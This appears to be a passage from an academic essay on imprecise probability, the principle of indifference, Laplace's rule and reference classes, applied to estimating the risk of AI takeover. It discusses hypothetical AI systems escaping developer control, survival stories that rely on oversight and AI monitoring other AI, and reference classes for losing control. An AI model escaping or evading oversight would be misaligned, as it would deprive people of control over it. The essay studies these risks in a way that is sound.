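Joyce mentions one way to avoid inertia, although he doesn't endorse it. A person could exclude priors that rule out a whole range of chances, along with those whose initial credence in heads is extreme. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. Suppose the person admits only priors that begin between 10% and 90%. One of them has α = 88,500 and β = 10,500, so it begins at 89.4%, and after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it has fallen only to 89%. In general, the interval never becomes narrower than it was at the start. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of α to β instead, but this also restricts only the initial credence, so it fails by the same theorem.

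She has to limit the strength of the priors, α + β. If no prior may count for more than 10 imaginary tosses, 500 heads in 1,000 tosses will narrow the interval from 0–100% to 49.5–50.5%. With a limit of 10,000, the interval would still be about 4.5–95.5%. A limit restores learning, but the evidence doesn't determine what the limit should be. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a general dilemma for people who adopted imprecise credences so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence, because the ways of escaping inertia seem to break that rule.

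Someone with a less strict view of evidence may find this drawback acceptable. Bradley (2022) claims in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not an issue for a large class of imprecise credences. In *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, Moss (2020) argues that rationality may place requirements on a representor as a whole and not just on each member. One such requirement would be that the strength of every prior in the representor stays below a single limit. The set of all beta priors violates this requirement, even though any beta prior on its own satisfies it.

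Another remedy is to discard probability functions that gave the new evidence too low a probability. In a simple version, a person removes every function that gave it a probability below some threshold, and conditionalises the rest. This would remove many of the strong priors that gave a high probability to almost all heads or almost all tails. But even a prior that gives probability 1 to the coin being fair gives exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses a probability of only 2.5%, and no other prior gives a higher one. A threshold of 5% would therefore leave the representor empty after that result.

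The order in which Ana sees the evidence can also affect which members remain in her representor. Suppose one member gives an escape a probability of 20%, a major cyberattack by an AI system 50%, and both together 18%. With a threshold of 30%, Ana will discard this member if the escape happens first. If the cyberattack happens first, she will keep it, and its probability for an escape will rise to 0.18/0.50 = 36%, so she will also keep it after the escape.

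Vallinder is more hopeful about keeping every member of the set but giving some members more weight than others as evidence accumulates. After the 1,000 tosses, a person could be more confident that the chance of heads is between 48% and 52% than that it is above 60%, even though her interval hasn't changed. Carr's objection to weighting the members of a set applies here too.

### AI incidents and takeover

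Dilation doesn't require an oracle or a painted coin. Suppose Ana's credence in takeover is 1–40%, and she is waiting to see whether an AI system escapes before 2040. Some members of her representor treat an escape as a sign of weak control, and give it the same probabilities as before, 0.9 if takeover is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. Others assume that an escape would alarm governments into acting, so that takeover is more likely to come without warning. They give an escape a probability of 0.3 if takeover is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. If members of both kinds cover the whole range from 1% to 40%, her interval will change like this:

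| Members | After an escape | After no escape |
|---|---|---|
| Escape as a sign of weak control | 2.9–67% | 0.1–8.7% |
| Escape as a useful alarm | 0.5–25% | 1.7–54% |
| All | 0.5–67% | 0.1–54% |

Ana's interval widens whether or not an escape occurs, because she hasn't decided what an escape would mean. Her credences still respond to the evidence, since the probabilities of the individual members change a great deal. Anyone who hears only the overall interval will miss this, so Ana should report the separate rows too. Evidence about how governments reacted to earlier incidents might also give her a reason to drop one kind of member.

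Inertia is harder to overcome here, because incidents are direct evidence of how often incidents happen but only indirect evidence about takeover. If Ana limited the strength of her priors, she could learn the rate of escapes from a long record of them. But the record would contain no takeovers, so she could not learn from it in the same way how often escapes lead to takeover. If her credence in takeover given an escape began as the whole interval from 0 to 1, it would stay there.

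Discarding poor predictors would not help much either. Ana's original precise credence in an escape before 2040 was 36%, and Ben's was about 30%. An escape would favour her probability function over his by a factor of only 1.2, although their credences in takeover differ by a factor of 100.

Incidents can raise the bottom of Ana's interval only if she sets two limits in advance: a minimum credence in takeover, above zero, and a minimum ratio of the probability of an incident if takeover is coming to its probability if it isn't. If the limits are 1% and 2, one escape will raise the bottom of her interval to about 2%. Ben can reject both limits without having mispredicted any incident, so Ana has to defend them on other grounds.

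## Can symmetry supply a number or narrow the interval?

Ana needs a minimum credence in takeover that she can defend without relying on incidents. The principle of indifference might supply a probability where frequencies can't, because it needs no record of past takeovers. It assigns equal credence to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. For example, someone who knows only that a die has six faces will usually give each face a probability of 1/6 before anyone throws it.

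### One kind of takeover or several

Either AI takeover happens before 2100 or it doesn't. If Ana's evidence doesn't distinguish the two possibilities, indifference gives takeover a probability of 1/2. But a takeover could come from one dominant system or from many systems that together leave humans without power. If her evidence doesn't distinguish "one system", "many systems" and "no takeover", each gets 1/3, and takeover gets 2/3. The answer depends on the partition, the list of mutually exclusive possibilities she applies indifference to.

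Other partitions give different probabilities. With one kind of takeover and nine kinds of future without one, takeover gets Ana's 10%. With 999 kinds of future without one, it gets Ben's 0.1%. There is no most detailed partition for Ana to use instead. She could always divide takeovers further, by the company that built the system or the month in which humans lost control, and she could divide the other futures just as finely.

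The same problem arises with quantities. Novack's *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* adapts an example of van Fraassen's in which a factory is about to make a square plate with sides of up to 2 inches. A visitor who spreads her credence evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2 to a side of at most 1 inch. If she spreads it evenly over the possible areas, she gives only 1/4 to an area of at most 1 square inch, although both conditions describe the same plates.

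Ana would face this choice even if she knew that the chance of takeover was between 1% and 30%. If she spread her credence evenly over that range, her credence in takeover would be 15.5%. But people often think about small risks in multiples, so that a rise from 1% to 3% seems as big as one from 10% to 30%. If she spread her credence evenly on that scale, her credence in takeover would be 8.5%.

### White's defence

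Roger White, who devised the puzzle of the painted coin, thinks that such cases rest on mistaken judgements about the evidence. Suppose Ana's evidence favours neither side when she compares takeover with no takeover, or no takeover with takeover by one system. White assumes that this kind of symmetry is transitive, so her evidence can't favour takeover over takeover by one system either. But takeover includes every case of takeover by one system and other cases too, so her evidence must favour it. This contradiction arises before anyone assigns a credence, so White concludes that indifference doesn't cause it and that at least one of the judgements of symmetry must be false.

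White's defence saves the principle but makes it much less useful, because it doesn't show which judgement is false. Ana still doesn't know whether to start at 1/2, 2/3 or somewhere else. Novack adds that it is hard to see how any of these judgements could be false for someone who knows nothing relevant. The factory's visitor has no reason to favour one length over another, or one area over another.

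Novack would rather give up transitivity. He borrows an example from Branden Fitelson, in which a witness to a robbery looks at pairs of colour swatches too similar to tell apart. The witness has no more reason to think that the getaway car matched one swatch in a pair than the other. Yet a long series of such pairs can lead from red to blue, and the witness may have good reason to think the car was red rather than blue. The example shows that transitivity can fail, but it depends on differences too small to see, whereas the difference between takeover and takeover by one system is easy to see.

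Evidential incomparability gives a better reason to doubt transitivity. Ana's evidence for takeover may come from tests of AI systems, and her evidence against it from how governments have handled other dangerous technologies. If she has no common scale for the two, her evidence may favour neither side and yet not support them equally. Takeover is better supported than takeover by one system, but the support for either may not be comparable with the support for no takeover. The judgements of symmetry would then all be true, but it would be a mistake to infer equal credences from them.

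This reply leaves Novack's own version of the principle intact, because that version requires only that a person not believe one proposition more than another without having more reason to believe it. Someone who suspends judgement meets that requirement. In *Principles of Indifference*, Eva (2019) mentions attempts to avoid the paradoxes with imprecise credences. For example, Ana could give the interval from 0 to 1 to takeover, to each kind of takeover and to no takeover. She would then treat them all alike under every partition, but the interval would be so wide that evidence may never narrow it.

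Williamson (2018) argues for indifference on practical grounds, since a person who wants to minimise her worst-case expected loss should satisfy it. Under the Brier score, for example, a credence of 1/2 in takeover has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whatever happens, while Ana's 10% has an inaccuracy of 0.01 if there is no takeover and 0.81 if there is one. The answer again depends on the partition. If Ana scores herself on the three possibilities and adds up the squared errors, she minimises her worst-case total by giving each possibility 1/3, and so giving takeover 2/3.

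### Does the principal principle imply indifference?

In 2017 James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson argued that the principal principle implies a version of the principle of indifference. If they are right, a person who matches her credences to known chances cannot consistently choose whatever credences she likes where she knows nothing.

Let A be the proposition that a certain coin lands heads, and suppose that Ana knows its chance, x, which is neither 0 nor 1. Let F be a proposition that seems unrelated to the coin, such as "there will be a takeover", and let f be her credence in it. The argument assumes that F is admissible, so learning it would leave her credence in A at x. Her credence that A and F are both true is therefore xf, and her credence that both are false is (1 − x)(1 − f). If she learns that A is true if and only if F is, her credence in A becomes

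xf / (xf + (1 − x)(1 − f)).

The argument also assumes that "A if and only if F" is admissible, because it seems to reveal nothing about how the coin landed. Her credence in A must then stay at x, so

xf / (xf + (1 − x)(1 − f)) = x.

Dividing both sides by x and rearranging gives f = xf + (1 − x)(1 − f). Subtracting xf from both sides gives (1 − x)f = (1 − x)(1 − f). Since x is not 1, f must equal 1 − f, so f is 1/2.

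With any other value of f, the statement would change Ana's credence in heads. If the coin has a 70% chance of heads and her credence in takeover is 10%, learning that the coin lands heads if and only if takeover is coming should lower her credence in heads to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. In the argument, this is a reason to change her credence in takeover, but she could instead conclude that the statement was inadmissible.

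Pettigrew (2017), in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, argues for the second conclusion. He proposes that a proposition is admissible for A only if every possible chance function makes it independent of A. "A if and only if F" fails this test. If the coin has a 70% chance of heads and takeover has an independent 10% chance, conditioning on the statement lowers the chance of heads to 21%, as Ana calculated. Pettigrew shows that, even when the argument's other conditions hold, the chance of A given the statement can take any value from 0 to 1.

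Pettigrew's test makes tomorrow's rain in Addis Ababa inadmissible for a coin toss in Quito, because someone with no evidence at all can't rule out a chance function that connects them. This may seem too strict, but Pettigrew accepts it. Such a person could think a positive connection more likely than a negative one, and forbidding that would assume indifference from the start.

Pettigrew also gives a counterexample to the conclusion. Suppose the chance that a sample of uranium will decay within the next hour could be anything from 0 to 1. A person whose credences are a weighted average of the possible chance functions satisfies his version of the principal principle. Depending on the weights, her credence that the sample will decay within the hour could be 20% or 90%.

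The new argument also faces the partition problem. If it worked for every proposition F, it would give 1/2 to takeover by one system, 1/2 to takeover by many and 1/2 to no takeover, which add up to 150%. Pettigrew states the result only for "atomic" propositions, which are not built out of simpler ones. But whether "takeover" is atomic depends on the language. It is atomic if the language has a single word for it, but not if the language defines it as "takeover by one system or takeover by many".

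Michael Titelbaum and Casey Hart object here, as they did about White's coin, that intuitions about "if and only if" statements are unreliable, so the feeling that this one is irrelevant to the toss is weak evidence that it is admissible.

*The Principal Principle and subjective Bayesianism* (Wallmann and Williamson, 2020) gives a related argument that needs fewer assumptions. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%, and your credence that a patient's cancer will return is 30%, perhaps because a competent expert thinks so. You then learn that either both will happen or neither will. The probability axioms now require your credence in rain to be exactly 50%, so the expert's opinion has as much influence as the chance. Wallmann and Williamson think you should at least be allowed to stay above 50%, because a chance is a better guide than an opinion.

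One could reply that "both" and "neither" were equally probable before you learned this, and that the news only ruled out the other cases. They answer that this reply assumes a rule they reject, that a conditional degree of belief must be a conditional probability. They would instead choose new credences whenever the evidence changes. Giving up the rule is a serious loss, since Ana and Ben rely on conditional probabilities whenever they learn from evidence.

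Symmetry would not give Ana a single number, because the result depends on how she divides up the possible futures. On Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism, evidence first limits a person's credences to a range, and she then adopts the most evenly spread probabilities in that range, those with the greatest entropy. If evidence about the chance of takeover limited Ana's credence to 1–30%, dividing the future into takeover and no takeover would give 30%, the value closest to 1/2. Dividing it into one kind of takeover and nine kinds of future without one would give 10%.

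On some accounts of chance, indifference conflicts with the principal principle instead of following from it. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 50% or 90%. Pairing each chance with each result of a toss gives four possibilities. If each gets a credence of 25%, the credence in heads given a 90% chance of heads is 50%, but the principal principle requires 90%. Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to anti humean chances*, argues that people who reject the Humean account can't satisfy both principles. They could apply indifference only to outcomes and not to chances, but that is another choice of partition.

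### Laplace's rule of succession

Ana has one more piece of evidence, which is that no takeover has happened so far. Pierre-Simon Laplace, a French mathematician, gave a rule for such records. It assumes that the event has the same unknown chance, p, in every year, that the years are independent, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally credible at the start. After n years without the event, the probability of m more years without it is

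∫(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp / ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The probability that the event happens within those m years is therefore m / (n + m + 1).

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. He took recorded history to cover 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds at 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood what causes the days and seasons.

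For takeover, m = 74, the number of years from 2027 to 2100, but n depends on when the count begins. It could begin in 1957, the year after the Dartmouth College workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, or in 2013, the year after a neural network's win in an image-recognition contest started the deep-learning boom. It could also include the roughly 10,000 years since people began to farm.

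| Count begins | Years without a takeover, to the end of 2026 | Probability of takeover by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years ago | 10,000 | 74 / 10,075 = 0.7% |
| 1957 | 70 | 74 / 145 = 51% |
| 2013 | 14 | 74 / 89 = 83% |

The shortest record gives the highest probability because it corrects the starting assumption least. Spreading credence evenly over the yearly chance of takeover treats a chance above 50% as just as likely as one below it. With no record at all, the probability of takeover within 74 years would then be 74/75, or 98.7%. If Ana instead spread her credence evenly over the chance of takeover in a 74-year period, she would start at 50%, and the 70 years without a takeover since 1957 would lower that to 34%, compared with 51% when she spreads it over the yearly chance.

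Dividing takeover into kinds also causes a problem here. The rule gives a takeover by one system a probability of 51%, because nobody has seen one since 1957, and it gives a takeover by many systems 51% for the same reason. If the two can't both happen, the probability of a takeover of either kind would be 102%.

The assumption of a constant chance is also implausible. A computer in 1957 could not have taken over the world, so that year is weak evidence about a year in which AI systems can do most of what people do. Ana's estimate from the record could be too low if the chance rises as systems improve, or too high if it falls as people learn to control them.

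### Walley's imprecise version

Laplace's even spread is the beta prior with α = 1 and β = 1. In 1996 Walley proposed using a set of priors instead. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the set contains every beta prior whose strength, α + β, equals a fixed number s. With s = 2, the set includes Laplace's prior and others whose initial probability for the event can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

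After n years without a takeover, the probability for the next year ranges from 0 to s / (n + s). Counting from 1957, this is 0 to 2/72, or 0 to 2.8%. To find the upper limit for the next 74 years, let α approach 2 and β approach 0. The probability of no takeover in year after year is then

(70/72) × (71/73) × … × (143/145) = (70 × 71) / (144 × 145) = 0.238,

because nearly all the numbers cancel. So the probability of takeover by the end of 2100 is between 0 and 76%. Counting from 2013 it would be 0 to 97%, and counting from 10,000 years ago 0 to 1.5%.

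Walley's model solves the partition problem for a given record by giving takeover the same interval whether Ana treats it as one possibility or divides it into two kinds. For next year, each kind and takeover as a whole get 0 to 2.8%, because priors that give a high probability to one kind give a low probability to the other. The interval can also shrink as evidence accumulates, because all the priors have the same limited strength.

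But only the top of the interval can fall. The bottom stays at 0 however long the record of years without a takeover becomes, so the model can't give Ana the minimum credence she needs. The top depends on s as well as on the starting date. Walley suggested small values of s, such as 1 or 2, and with s = 1 and a 1957 start the interval would be 0 to 51%. Ana's 10% and Ben's 0.1% fit inside either interval.

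### Four survival stories

Indifference might work better on a detailed argument than on a bare question. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful;
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans research into such systems;
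- alignment, in which powerful systems don't destroy humanity because of the goals they have;
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity.

They treat these as layers of protection. Humanity is doomed only if all four fail, so the probability of doom is the product of four probabilities of failure, each conditional on the failure of the earlier layers. They consider a period of a few thousand years and define "doom" as extinction, a drastic fall in population for thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Losing political control alone does not count, so the definition excludes some takeovers.

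If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of success, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues attribute this estimate to a "moderate optimist". A strong optimist who gives each layer 90% gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each layer 10% gets about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues defend a substantial probability by arguing that each story faces serious difficulties, not by appealing to symmetry.

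In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) asks what someone who really was indifferent should say. He points out that some oversight methods would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, which works only if the monitors are aligned. Suppose half of oversight's 50% chance of success comes from such methods. If alignment has already failed, those methods are unavailable, so oversight's chance falls to 25% and the probability of doom rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4%. If instead a third of successful oversight depends on aligned AI, a third on a ban and a third on neither, oversight's chance is only 1/6 once the other layers have failed, and the probability of doom is 10.4%.

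Grossi also adds a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Giving this layer a 50% chance of success halves the original probability of doom to 3.1%. But if the layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of success, the probability of doom falls to 0.39%. He concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown layer a number or even a range, and so probably none for giving one to doom.

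The same rule can also give a high probability of doom. Suppose someone lists four ways in which AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 50% chance, conditional on the earlier ones not happening. Humanity then survives only if it avoids all four, so the probability of doom is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%. The only difference from the calculation that gives 6.25% is that the list contains ways to be destroyed rather than ways to survive.

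Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, suggests using both kinds of list to set bounds on the probability of doom. A list of survival stories tends to give an upper bound, because it may omit some ways to survive. For example, it may omit the possibility that many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check even though humans control none of them. A list of destruction stories may also be incomplete, so it tends to give a lower bound. If the lower bound came out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

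In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method strictly gives an upper bound, but doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. They also say that they don't regard their four stories as "uniquely correct". Dung's bounds hold only if the probabilities on each list are sound. The 6.25% that results from giving every layer 50% is not an upper bound, since Grossi's closer look at oversight raised it to 10.4%. Using 50% throughout also puts the supposed lower bound at 93.75%, far above the supposed upper bound of 6.25%.

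### Random moments and birth ranks

Two other arguments assume that we have no special place in history. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that his visit was equally likely to come at any point in the wall's life. There was therefore a 50% chance that he was visiting during the middle half of its life, which would mean it had between 2⅔ and 24 years left. The wall came down 20 years later, in 1989. By the same reasoning, something that has lasted n years will end within the next m years with probability m / (n + m).

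If 2026 is a random moment in a takeover-free period that began in 1957, the probability that this period ends by 2100 is 74/144, or 51%, nearly the same as Laplace's rule gives. If it is a random moment in human existence, which began about 200,000 years ago, the probability that human existence ends by 2100 is about 0.04%. Gott had some reason to treat the timing of his visit as random, because nothing about the wall's future determined when he came. It is harder to believe that the timing is random for people who ask about takeover, because they may well be asking now for a reason connected to the risk, namely that AI systems are becoming more powerful.

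The doomsday argument, due to Brandon Carter and John Leslie, applies similar reasoning to people instead of moments, and concerns extinction rather than takeover. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far. Suppose the eventual total will be either 200 billion, because humanity soon dies out, or 200 trillion. If you treat yourself as a random one of all the humans who will ever be born, your place in the order of births is 1,000 times more probable if the total is 200 billion. A prior credence of 1% in early extinction would then rise to 91%, and one of 0.1% would rise to 50%.

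Teruji Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) uses a version of the principal principle to resist this conclusion. Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether humanity dies out soon or has a long future. The doomsday argument would make you almost certain of early extinction. But your birth rank is a fact about the past, so it is normally admissible evidence, and your credence should equal the coin's chance of 50%. Even if you don't know the chance of extinction, your birth rank gives you no reason to move away from the expected chance. Thomas's reply therefore removes an argument for a high probability but doesn't provide another estimate.

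### Which symmetries does the evidence support?

A symmetry justifies equal probabilities when there is evidence that the outcomes come about in the same way, as with the slots on Hoefer's roulette wheel. Someone could discover a magnet under one slot, which would be a reason to abandon the equal probabilities. By contrast, no experiment could show that "one system, many systems, no takeover" is a better or worse list than "takeover, no takeover", because both describe the same futures.

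Evidence supports some symmetries relevant to takeover. Suppose two companies run nearly identical AI systems under nearly identical controls. Ana then has good reason to give each the same probability of letting a system escape, and to drop any member of her representor that assigns them different probabilities. But the symmetry fixes only the ratio between the two probabilities. Both could be 1% or both could be 40%, and her interval for takeover could stay as wide as before.

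The figures for takeover and doom depend on choices of description: how to divide the future, which quantity to spread credence over, and whether to list ways of surviving or ways of being destroyed. Evidence is more useful for choosing when to begin the count. Ana can ask whether the coming decades will most resemble the centuries before computers, the decades since 1957 or the years since 2013. If she could defend one starting date, she would have a reason to prefer some of these figures to others, but the bottom of Walley's interval would still be 0.

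## Can reference classes narrow the interval?

Choosing a starting date for the count of takeover-free years means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency one uses to estimate the probability of a new case. Ana could also compare AI with earlier inventions, newly evolved species or faulty products. Some of these classes contain real disasters, so they might raise the bottom of her interval, which a record of uneventful years can't do. But AI resembles the members of each class in some ways, and the classes give very different frequencies.

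### The reference class problem

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a well-known puzzle about gatecrashers. A thousand people attended a rodeo, but only ten paid. Ten of the spectators were former boy scouts, nine of whom paid. Three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred was the only Canadian former scout there. The probability that he didn't pay seems to be 99% if we think of him as a spectator, 10% as a former scout and 33% as a Canadian.

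The philosopher Alan Hájek distinguishes two forms of this problem. The metaphysical problem is what Alfred's probability really is, if it changes with the description. The epistemological problem is which probability should guide someone who has to make a judgement about him. Hájek thinks the metaphysical problem disappears once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. Alfred then has one probability given that he is a scout and another given that he is a Canadian, and these don't contradict each other. But the epistemological problem remains, because the person still has to choose which of these probabilities to use.

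Hájek argues that the reference class problem affects every account of probability that offers real guidance, though many philosophers think it affects only accounts that define probabilities as frequencies. The probabilities that the principle of indifference assigns depend on how a person lists the possibilities. A propensity that belongs to repeatable conditions depends on which conditions she specifies, and the degree to which evidence supports a proposition depends on what she counts as her evidence. If she matches her credences to known frequencies, she has to decide which frequencies to use.

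Some accounts of probability avoid the reference class problem. One attributes a basic, unexplained tendency to each single situation, and another permits any coherent credence. Hájek calls these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide her beliefs or decisions. In medicine, Jonathan Fuller has proposed treating probabilities about individual patients as credences. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, objects that this misses the real difficulty. Like Ana, a doctor who calls her number a credence still has to decide which objective considerations it should reflect.

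### Rules for choosing a class

Direct inference means setting one's credence about a single case equal to the frequency in a class that contains it. The standard rule, which the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach gave in 1949, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Roth and Tolbert give an example of someone ignoring a narrower class. The historian John Hope Franklin was a member of the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most of the attendants were black and few of the members were. A white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin didn't, so she would have correctly concluded that he wasn't an attendant if she had used the class of black people at the club without a uniform.

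Narrower classes also make predictions more accurate on average. Suppose two designs of AI system are equally common, and 30% of systems of the first design and 10% of the second escape their developers' control. A forecaster who gives every system a 20% chance of escaping will have an average Brier score of 0.16. If she uses each design's own frequency instead, her score improves to 0.15. Thorn argues more generally, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, that under certain conditions preferring narrower classes gives the best accuracy under every proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credences.

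But narrow classes usually contain fewer cases. Suppose that companies have run 2,000 autonomous AI systems and 40 of them have escaped, a rate of 2%. Only five of the 2,000 had the same design as a system that a company is about to release, and one of those five escaped. The escape rate in the narrow class is 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 72%, compared with 1.4% to 2.7% for the broad class.

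Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed rules for such cases. They say that two intervals conflict if neither contains the other.

- If one class is part of another and their intervals conflict, use the interval of the narrower class.
- If one class is part of another and their intervals don't conflict, use the more precise interval.
- If two classes merely overlap, use the range from the lower of the two bottom ends to the higher of the two top ends.

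The interval for the new system's design contains the narrower interval for all systems, so the second rule gives 1.4–2.7%. If one more of the five systems with that design had escaped, making two, the design's interval would have been 5–85%. That would have conflicted with the interval for all systems, so the first rule would have given 5–85%, a much less precise estimate.

One way to avoid this jump is to treat the broad class as a prior and the narrow class as new evidence. If the prior counts for s imaginary cases, one escape in five gives the new system a probability of

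(0.02s + 1) / (s + 5).

This is 8% if s is 10 and 2.1% if s is 1,000. The value of s reflects how much escape rates differ between designs. A statistician could estimate it from data on a hundred designs, but with data on only one, she has to judge how similar that design is to the others.

The rule for overlapping classes has a different fault: it puts the probability between the frequencies in the two classes, but the probability can lie outside that range. In Alfred's case, the first rule discards the 99% and the third gives a range of 10–33% for his having failed to pay. But he must have paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people did, so one of them was both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who was. Even without this calculation, being a scout and being a Canadian each make it more likely that he paid, so the two together might favour it more strongly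 than either does alone. Thorn's (2019) *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* deals with cases like this, in which there are good statistics for two classes but not for their overlap. A superhuman AI system would be both an invention and a new kind of intelligent agent, and there are no statistics on things that are both.

Kyburg (1989), in *Beyond Specificity*, shows that it also matters how a case arises. A room contains ten cages. Nine of them hold one sparrow and two penguins each, and the tenth holds 171 sparrows and two penguins. Of the 200 birds in the room, 180 (90%) can fly. But if someone picks a cage at random and then a random bird from that cage, the probability that the bird can fly is only about 40%, because nine of the ten cages hold mostly penguins. We don't know of any narrower class of birds that would correct the 90% figure. Similarly, if most of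 the records in an AI incident database come from a few widely used systems, the overall rate may be a poor guide to the next new system.

Kyburg adds that if one sample is part of another, we should normally trust the larger one. This assumes that both samples come from the same population. People who disagree about whether to count takeover-free years from 1957 or 2013 disagree about that assumption.

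There must also be limits on what counts as a class. The narrowest class that contains an AI takeover before 2100 contains nothing else, so its frequency is uninformative. Someone could also make up a class consisting of that takeover and a million sunrises. Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* discusses both uninformative frequencies and such artificial classes, which philosophers call gerrymandered. The class with the sunrises is easy to reject, but it is harder to say whether a class of "threatening inventions" is gerrymandered, since somebody has to decide which inventions were threatening.

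### Six classes for superhuman AI

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most detailed attempt to find reference classes for this risk. Freitas-Groff estimates the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans will cause human extinction. He also estimates what share of the resources otherwise available to humans such AGI will end up controlling, and calls this takeover. His usage differs from the definition given earlier, because AI systems could control a large share of resources in ways that people want.

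The table gives his results for the first 50 years of superhuman AI. The means are weighted averages of the estimates within each class.

| Class | Extinction: lowest to highest | Extinction: mean | Share of resources: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species with superior abilities | 0–67% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% | – |
| Earlier inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 13.7% |
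| AI systems to date | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defective products | almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% | – |
| Governments and corporations | – | – | 20% |
| **All classes** | | **3.8%** | **15.7%** |

The species class starts from what happened to large animals when humans arrived. About half of the species and two thirds of the genera died out. But Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by other intelligent animals, so the average falls from 50% to about 6% if all eight species of great ape belong in the class, and to 0.1% if all 450 or so species of primate do. He includes all three figures, along with estimates of how many island birds died out after people introduced new mammals. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would do as much in 50 years as humans did over thousands, and half to the assumption that it would act no faster than a biological species. Under the second assumption,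 the figures based on humans fall to zero.

The invention class contains no extinctions, so the results depend heavily on the prior. He uses a beta prior with α and β both equal to 0.5, which gives a probability of

1 / (2 + 2n)

after n threatening inventions without an extinction. For the first ten years after an invention, he gets 4.5% by counting broad categories, of which there are about ten, and 0.5% by counting individual inventions, of which there are about 90. The history is the same in both cases. He suspects that these figures are too high, because they ignore everything else people know about human survival. He expects the figures from known threats such as asteroids to be too low, because a system with goals could be more thorough than an accident. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be alive to record a past in which humans had died out.

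Freitas-Groff combines the classes by giving the most weight to species, then to known threats, and much less to the others. The ordinary weighted average for extinction is 3.8%, but a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small estimates more influence, is equivalent to 0.03%. Across different ways of interpreting and combining the classes, his estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of resources. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between the two ranges.

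These ranges don't set firm limits on Ana's credence. The mean for known threats, 0.005%, is below 1 in 10,000, so anyone who relied only on that class would end up below the range. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and offers the results as a starting point for further judgement. But he concludes that the risk isn't negligible, and that most of the classes don't support a probability of doom above 50%.

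### Is any class relevant to losing control?

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay on AI as Normal Technology, deny that any such class can support a probability. They accept that even car insurance has no single correct class, but an insurer who chooses a different set of past accidents might change a driver's estimated risk by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

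Narayanan and Kapoor quote a more optimistic view of reference classes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting. Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone, which in 2015 would have been the first by any country, belonged to several familiar classes: failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. He thinks forecasters can find such classes even for the collapse of the Soviet Union. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these events may be as unusual as geopolitics gets, but are far less unusual than extinction caused by AI.

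Freitas-Groff thinks the species class is relevant because many arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general. One of them, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with almost any goal have reason to protect themselves and acquire resources. If that is true of all intelligent agents, it should be true of intelligent animals, so their history is a test of the argument. This is a fair reply to the claim that the class is uninformative, but the test is weak because only one intelligent species has had a large effect.

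The species class also gives no evidence about control, because mammoths didn't design humans, choose their goals or have any way to switch them off. People designed the earlier inventions, but those inventions had no goals of their own. Governments and corporations are a closer match, since people create them and they can pursue aims that their founders would reject. But they are made up of people, and Freitas-Groff uses them only to estimate shares of resources. So on losing control of a superintelligent system, Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about the classes people have proposed so far.

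### One prediction and many

A forecaster who follows Tetlock's method and uses reference classes for hundreds of political events can find out which classes work, but neither side can do this for AI takeover. Roth and Tolbert explain why having many events helps.

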